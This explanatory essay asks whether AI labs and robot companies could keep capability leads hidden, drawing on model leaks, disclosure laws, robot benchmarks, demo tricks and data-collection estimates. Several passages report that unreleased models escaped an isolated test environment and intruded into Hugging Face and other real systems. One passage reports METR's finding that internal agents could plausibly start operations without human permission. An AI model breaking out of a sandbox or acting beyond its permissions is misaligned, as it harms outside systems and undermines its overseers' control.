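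Anthropic and OpenAI both gave safety as the reason for their recent delays. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. Although companies might cite safety even if they also wanted to keep an advantage, both disclosed the dangerous abilities before the general public could use the models, which a company trying to hide a lead would be unlikely to do.

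How long a model stays hidden is also different from how far ahead it is. Mythos Preview was secret for 30 days, but a competitor might have needed much longer to match it. Estimating that lead would require comparable tests of rival models, but companies often test their models differently.

### How outsiders learned of unreleased models

The public learned of Mythos Preview through a mistake in Anthropic's website software. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. The software made files public unless a user changed a setting. The files included a draft announcement of Mythos, which claimed that the model was far ahead of any other in cybersecurity. When Nolan asked about Mythos, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model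 with a small group of customers and said it was the most capable the company had built.

The leak came 12 days before the official announcement. Unlike the early reports on the F-117, it included Anthropic's own performance claims, because the leaked document was nearly ready for publication. Those claims were part of a planned launch, so careful readers would have discounted them slightly, but Anthropic's later tests did show a large improvement over its previous best model.

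Even a project that many employees know about can stay secret for a month. Suppose that 1,000 employees know about a model and each has a 1% chance per year of disclosing it. The leak formula then gives a 44% chance that the model stays secret for 30 days, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance that it stays secret for a year. Keeping a secret for a few weeks is therefore poor evidence that the same company could keep one for five years.

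OpenAI's research prototype became publicly known because of the damage it did. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI revealed in a blog post on 21 July that its models had been involved. They had escaped from an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. A week later OpenAI (2026) said that the unreleased model among them was an internal research prototype, which it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

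Outsiders might never have heard of this prototype without the intrusion, since no launch would have revealed it. The case is the best evidence that a laboratory can have a highly capable model that appears on no public list. It is weaker evidence of a large hidden lead, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers. The prototype may still have been better at some things, since models of the same scale can differ in skill.

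Companies can be slow to disclose such incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also admitted, in the following weeks, that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, but the company did not disclose it until the end of July. The company involved in a breach of an Australian Medicare portal knew about it in August 2026, and the government found out in September. OpenAI, along with two outside organisations, published a detailed account of the Hugging Face intrusion on 26 August, but Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI still left some matters undisclosed.

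OpenAI has also deliberately revealed unreleased models by publishing their mathematics. In February 2026, it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems and shared the attempted proofs (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points can be the same distance apart. It later said it had found the result while evaluating an unreleased model. By 1 August, it had published ten more results from what it called an internal version of Astra. In October, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by another unreleased model.

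A proof is unusually good evidence of hidden capability because mathematicians can check it without access to the model. For some results, OpenAI also supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A company that publishes a proof gains considerable credit and reveals little to competitors about how the model works. Under the disclosure models, a firm in that position should show its good results early, and OpenAI did so before it was ready to sell the product.

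Published proofs still give a selective picture. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten August results, but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. He implies that the success rate can't be calculated without the number of failures. Other laboratories have published similar work. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports advances from Anthropic and Google, one of them made by an unreleased research version of a model.

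### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are state laws on frontier models, roughly the largest and most capable general-purpose models. The California and New York laws explicitly address models that a company uses only internally.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Before such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's risks. It must also publish a general plan that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and send the state a quarterly summary of its assessments of those risks. The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent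 danger of death or serious injury.

The quarterly summaries are confidential, so California's officials may know about a model before the public does, though they may not know much about it. Kwon and Casper note that companies submit summaries without the underlying test data, and that the law provides no independent way to check them. The law also requires a review before a company uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the business, but doesn't define the word.

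New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar thresholds and also requires confidential quarterly summaries about internal use. According to Kwon and Casper's January 2026 analysis, it differs mainly in requiring developers to register and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state learns from registration which companies to watch, but not which internal models they have.

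The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Under the act's code of practice, a developer must describe how it uses such a model, including in developing other models. But the detailed report is due when the company puts the model on the European market, so a model that is never released may not need one. The act probably covers some systems that a company uses internally, but it exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research, and a laboratory could argue about where research ends and ordinary work begins.

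### Whether these laws cover robots

Most robot control models are probably far too small for these laws. Nvidia's GR00T N1, for example, took about 50,000 hours of H100 chip time. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the training took at most about

50,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

This is less than 1/500 of the Californian threshold and less than 1/50 of the European one. A start-up may also fall short of the $500 million revenue threshold. Tesla's revenue easily exceeds that figure, but revenue alone would not bring Optimus under SB 53.

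California's SB 53 counts a model's original training as well as later adjustments toward its computing threshold, so a general-purpose frontier model adapted to control robots could exceed that threshold. If OpenAI controls its robots with models such as Astra, their software might fall under SB 53 even if the law placed no special duties on the robot project itself.

Even then, the company would have to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe, but it would not have to report how well the robot folds clothes or how many prototypes it had built. A company could legally hide a humanoid years ahead of its rivals, provided it complied with ordinary rules such as those on workplace accidents.

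### Proposals for more disclosure, and the objections

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for reporting on internal models. It lists 15 questions that companies should answer about the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly changed how they used the models. They would publish a general summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts.

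Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies start with four of the questions:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it will do if it sees them
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones
- what safeguards the company applies to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The question about capabilities would be the most useful for estimating hidden leads. If a company had to report every 90 days whether its internal models were far better than its public ones at finding software flaws, for example, it could not hide a large lead in that skill for years without lying. The public would still learn little about skills the company did not consider relevant to safety, which could easily include robot control.

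Companies have reasonable objections. Charnock and colleagues accept that rivals could use details of computing power to learn about a new training run well before release. If a company reported that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might hurry to do the same. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, bypass them. The proposed solution is to keep public statements general, but outsiders may learn very little from statements too vague to help rivals.

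Theft is a more serious concern than rivals reading reports. AI Frontiers argues that a state wanting to reach the leading edge would have to steal a model while it was still internal, so news that one exists could help it choose a target. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. METR, which favours more openness, concedes that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret gives some protection. But AI Frontiers still wants the government to require more information about internal models, so the risk of theft is mostly a reason to tell officials in confidence instead of telling the public.

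Officials would still need to know whether the reports were true. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first large attempt at an independent check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

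METR had much better access than outsiders usually get, but the companies kept a good deal of control. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and they could remove private information from the public report. METR also avoided inviting comparisons of the companies' capabilities. The exercise shows that independent experts can examine unreleased models, but readers can't tell from the report which company was ahead or by how much.

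To narrow the gap between internal and public models, AI Futures Notes tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. The concern is that safety delays leave companies with much better models than everyone else, so society has less time to understand what AI can do. Earlier release could help criminals in the short term, according to the post, and would let rivals use the models in their own research, which may be the biggest drawback. The post also notes that further thought could change its conclusion.

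### What carries over to robots

A robot company can withhold a control model the way OpenAI or Anthropic withholds a chatbot. It can keep selling robots with last year's software while its own machines run something better, and customers who take the robots apart will learn nothing about the newer version. Developing the software may not require a robotics project. If general-purpose models are good at controlling robots, a laboratory that withholds its best general model may also be withholding the best robot controller, possibly without having tested it on a robot.

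But a company usually benefits less from hiding a better robot controller than from hiding a better coding model. A laboratory can use a coding model to speed up its own work, but a robot that clears tables does little for a robotics laboratory, so the company must sell it or find work for it. The main exceptions are companies such as Tesla and Amazon, which could use many robots in their own factories or warehouses.

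It is also harder to show that a robot controller works. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and engineers can test a model's programming on thousands of tasks overnight. A company must eventually test a robot controller on real machines, because simulations aren't accurate enough. Samsung's Kris Hauser said a factory would want a robot to succeed at a task 99.99% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot meets that rate, a company would need about 30,000 successful attempts in a row. If each attempt takes five minutes, including the time to put everything back, ten robots would need 250 hours each, or about six working weeks.

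A company could run that trial in one closed building, but it would show only that the robots could do one task in one place. To show that a household robot can cope with unfamiliar kitchens, the company has to test it in many homes, where residents will see how often it fails.

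## How far ahead a hidden robot could be

Estimating how far ahead a hidden robot could be requires knowing how good the public ones are, which is hard to establish. Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, a profile of a start-up that tests robots, claims that laboratories evaluate their models in-house and that nobody knows how good anyone else's are. Robocurve has a commercial interest in that claim, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* largely agrees. It finds almost no independent evaluation of the leading American models, including those of Generalist, Skild, Figure and 1X, which the public knows mainly from the companies' own videos and blog posts.

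### What the best public robots can do

One of the largest independent tests is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which control models operate a simulated two-armed, wheeled robot to do whole household chores. In 2025 the winner completed 12.4% of its runs on hidden tests, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. A year later the second-placed entry completed 41.2% of its 2,000 runs, 20 at each of 100 tasks, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 contest had twice as many tasks, and its time limit was 1.5 times the average human's time, down from twice. The rules also forbid teams to repeat a run and submit the best result (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026).

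*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, claims a slightly higher rate of 45.4%. That figure comes from the contest's public test scenes, which developers can study in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a result from hidden scenes.

Humanoids do badly at tasks that need fingers. On 25 November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis published results for nine general-purpose AI models, each controlling a simulated Unitree G1. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. All nine models could walk the robot to its goal without moving any packages. But they got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong,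 in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, adds that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it.

Longer jobs are harder still. The first results of Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test of complete workflows such as making a drink in a café, came out three days later. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none of nine AI models finished any of the 16 workflows with a realistic robot body. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 short tasks when it could do them separately. Part of the difference is that each added step is another chance to fail. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes a ten-step job only about 35% of the time.

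Tests on real robots are smaller. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven models in pairs, in more than 600 trials on real robot arms. This ranks the models but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough for a particular job. *Nebius Build Berlin* (Arkhangelsky, 2026) gives a more practical measure for four open-source models that Arkhangelsky's team tested on picking up and placing objects. In April 2026 the best worked at 5% of human speed and needed a person's help about every four minutes. The Shanghai team's own trials covered 12 tabletop tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Its system succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 26.7% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, an open model from 2025.

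The best commercial robots may be considerably better than these open models. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and hanging up a buttoned shirt, and expected robots to need years to complete them. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Progress was faster than Holson expected, though completing a challenge once doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

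### Claims that went further than the evidence

The best-known factory trial of a humanoid robot, run by Figure at BMW's plant in South Carolina, led to a public dispute over its scale. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had described a fleet of robots working at the plant. In April 2025 Fortune reported that, according to BMW, only one robot at a time was handling parts there, and that it had until recently practised outside production hours. Adcock called the article a misrepresentation and threatened legal action. That November Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours during the trial, and BMW later gave similar totals.

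Those totals work out at 72 parts an hour. The robots evidently did useful work, but only one repetitive job in one place, much less than Adcock's earlier description suggested. Most factory robots are less independent than these. Epoch AI, a research organisation, leaves the large majority of deployed industrial robots out of its assessment of autonomous machines because they follow scripts or have a human operator.

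At Tesla's October 2024 event, the closest thing to an answer was a voice from one of the robots telling a guest that a person was assisting it. 1X was more open about its household robot, Neo. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that early customers would have to accept some remote operation because the company needed the recordings to improve the robot. He also said that operators would connect only with the owner's permission. Someone who saw only the launch film, however, could easily have thought the robot was working alone.

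Production plans deserve similar caution. Pearl (2026) reports in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* that Boston Dynamics told investors in May it planned to make 30,000 humanoids by 2028. That month, the news site Semafor claimed that the company was making four a month. Boston Dynamics may well speed up once its factory is ready, but the plan is not evidence that its robots can already do the work.

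### How to read a demonstration

A viewer should first find out who or what is controlling the robot. A company can call a robot autonomous even though a person picks each task, plans the route or steps in when the machine gets stuck. X-Humanoid (2026), the maker of the robot that won a Beijing obstacle contest in April, claims that most of the other entrants needed remote help, preset routes or people on the course. The company had a reason to belittle its rivals, but it is still useful to check a film for these three kinds of help. The most informative figure is how often a person intervened.

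Speed is easier to check, because people, liquids and falling objects in the shot reveal whether someone has sped up the film. Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra model use robot arms to stand three bottles upright. The median time was 16.6 minutes, which would last 50 seconds in a film at 20 times normal speed. After the researchers changed the control software but not the model, the median fell to four minutes and successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten.

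The number of takes matters more than most viewers realise. If a robot succeeds with probability s on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n takes is

1 − (1 − s)^n

A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 takes, so a film of one success shows little more than that the task is possible. An uncut film of 30 successes in a row would be far stronger evidence. If the company had not chosen it from a larger set, a viewer could be 95% confident that the robot fails less than about 10% of the time under those conditions.

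The conditions in a company's film may be unusually easy, though. Understanding Robots describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface but had trouble on a thick, high-friction carpet. The company then bought a lot of carpets for it to practise on. In Arkhangelsky's tests, covering a camera cut the success rate of Nvidia's GR00T model by 22 percentage points and another model's by only six. Viewers can't see such weaknesses in a film shot in a company's own kitchen. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 clear up cartons and fetch medicine in a kitchen their system had not seen before. That is better evidence of general ability, but two chores in one kitchen don't show how often the robot would succeed in other kitchens.

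How a robot fails also matters. Artificial Analysis ran a separate dishwasher test with a breakable dish, and seven of the nine models broke it at least once, even though they had information that it was fragile. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human record for 100 metres, but the racing robots stopped by running into a barrier, and one caught fire. A company could truthfully advertise the record without mentioning the collisions or the fire.

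### What money and secrecy could fix

Developers most often blame the robots' slow progress on too little training data, poor hands and low reliability. Money helps with all three, but secrecy makes reliability worse.

A rich company can buy data by hiring more people to record movements. It can also buy better hands, up to a point. Musk has said that the hand and forearm account for most of the engineering difficulty in Optimus. A secret laboratory could build a few dozen excellent hands at great expense without attracting much notice. But a robot must also be able to use its fingers. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman considers the robot's "brain" harder to build than its body. The simulated laundry test supports his view, because the models failed even with simulated hands that never wear out.

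Reliability is the hardest of the three to improve in secret. According to Understanding Robots, the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. At that pace, the 30,000 or so trials needed to demonstrate a 99.99% success rate would take six robots about nine months. More robots would shorten the testing but not add variety. Nobody at Fauna had thought of the carpet, and a secret laboratory has fewer chances to find such surprises. It can rent houses and furnish them differently, but its own staff will test the robot there, and they know how to avoid confusing it.

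### How much data a secret laboratory could collect

The following estimate rests on assumptions, not on any company's records. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 data collectors, about as many as OpenAI is known to have had, and each produces five usable hours a day on 250 days a year. The rest of the working day goes on resetting objects, repairs and recordings that nobody can use. The laboratory then collects

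100 × 5 × 250 = 125,000 hours a year

The table compares this with collections that companies and contest organisers have described publicly. The figures for the American start-up Dyna and the Chinese retailer JD come from *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, in the newsletter topicqueue, which notes that both are self-reported. Generalist published its own figure in November 2025.

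| Collection | Hours | Time 100 collectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR 2026, a simulated robot under human control | About 1,950 | 4 working days |
| JD, real robots | More than 8,000 | 16 working days |
| JD, video of people | More than 53,000 | 5 months |
| Generalist, real-world handling of objects | 270,000 | 2.2 years |
| Dyna, video of people | Up to 1 million | 8 years |

An hour of video is probably less useful for training a robot than an hour of recordings from its own joints, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Even so, a secret laboratory of this size would not be ahead. Generalist said it was adding 10,000 hours a week, so it could collect the laboratory's yearly total in about three months.

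A much larger effort could get ahead. With 1,000 collectors, a company would have 2.5 million hours of data after two years. Generalist had about 800,000 hours by late 2026 if it kept up its pace. To reach 2.5 million, it would need over three more years at that pace, or less than two if it doubled its pace every year. At an assumed $100,000 a year per collector, including equipment, the programme would cost $200 million, which several technology companies could easily afford. Keeping it secret would be harder. If each collector had a 0.1% chance per year of disclosing the project, the chance of a disclosure within two years would be 86%.

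A company with a two- or three-year lead in data might have a much smaller lead in ability. A company that already had a really dependable household robot would be about three to six years ahead of public systems, if their recent rate of progress continued. Between the 2025 and 2026 BEHAVIOR contests, the success rate rose from 12.4% to 41.2%, so the odds of completing a task rose fivefold, from about 0.14 to 0.70. If the odds kept rising fivefold each year, public systems would reach 99% success in about three years and 99.99% in about six.

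This measure is crude because it uses two contests with different tasks, compares a winner with a runner-up, and assumes that progress in simulation carries over to real kitchens. Still, the two calculations suggest that a company using known methods could be a year or perhaps two ahead of the best public robot without outsiders knowing. A lead of three years or more would take a data operation so large that people would probably hear of it, and a robot indistinguishable from a person would need an even longer lead.

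### If a better method makes the hours irrelevant

The estimate depends on the assumption that a capable robot needs an enormous number of recordings. Someone who believes in a large hidden lead can reject this assumption, and some of the best evidence from 2026 supports doing so.

Dyna and JD both found that training on more video of people produced better robot models. Such video is cheap, and much of it already exists. Simulation could supply a lot of the practice, and general-purpose AI models may need even less practice. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes an entry that came ninth in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. The team trained a model on all 1,950 hours of demonstrations, but let GPT-6 Astra control the robot in 14 tasks where it had done better in the team's own trials. Astra averaged 0.639 on those tasks and the trained model 0.108, on a scale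 from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished tasks. Choosing the tasks this way exaggerates the difference, but Astra had only practised on a few examples and written itself notes.

He and colleagues cite another team that tried Astra on all 100 tasks. That team gave Astra written knowledge drawn from demonstrations, without retraining it, and reported that it succeeded at 37% of tasks. Astra had only one attempt per task, so this result is too uncertain to distinguish from the 41.2% achieved by the runner-up, which had trained on every demonstration.

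Astra also shows how a company could have such an ability without outsiders suspecting. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, OpenAI launched the model in September 2026 with demonstrations of office work and 3D modelling, and its skill with robots surprised researchers in the following weeks. OpenAI had been using Astra internally for at least a month before the launch. A company that kept a better general model internal could hide a better robot controller in the same way. Perhaps ten people would know how well it worked. If one of them had also found a more efficient way to learn from video, the method might fit in a few pages of code.

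This argument seriously weakens any bound based on counting hours, but other limits remain. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, and the second team's system needed over 400 minutes per task, including preparation. Understanding Robots found that on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, Astra did well where general knowledge helped and struggled with precise handling. A better method might fix these faults too, but the company would still have to build good hands and test them in many homes. Methods are also hard to keep exclusive. Dyna and JD independently reached similar conclusions about video, which suggests that the lead from a secret discovery in this area might last only until another laboratory made the same discovery.

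An independent test could distinguish between the two views. Testers would run two models on the same robot, one trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of robot recordings and the other on almost none. They would test both in homes that neither developer had seen, and count successes and interventions over at least a thousand attempts. If the model with few recordings did as well at a useful speed, the number of data collectors would be a poor measure of how advanced a laboratory was, and a small, quiet team could be several years ahead. If that model failed mainly at gripping and precise placement, while the other succeeded, recordings would still matter and a long lead would require a large workforce.

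Until someone runs such a test, newly revealed robots can serve as a rougher check. When a company shows an unusually good robot, outsiders can find out how much data the company collected beforehand. OpenAI's demonstration, planned for 2027, could be an early case. If its robot handles unfamiliar objects reliably after a programme with only about 100 data collectors, that would support the view that method matters more than hours of data.
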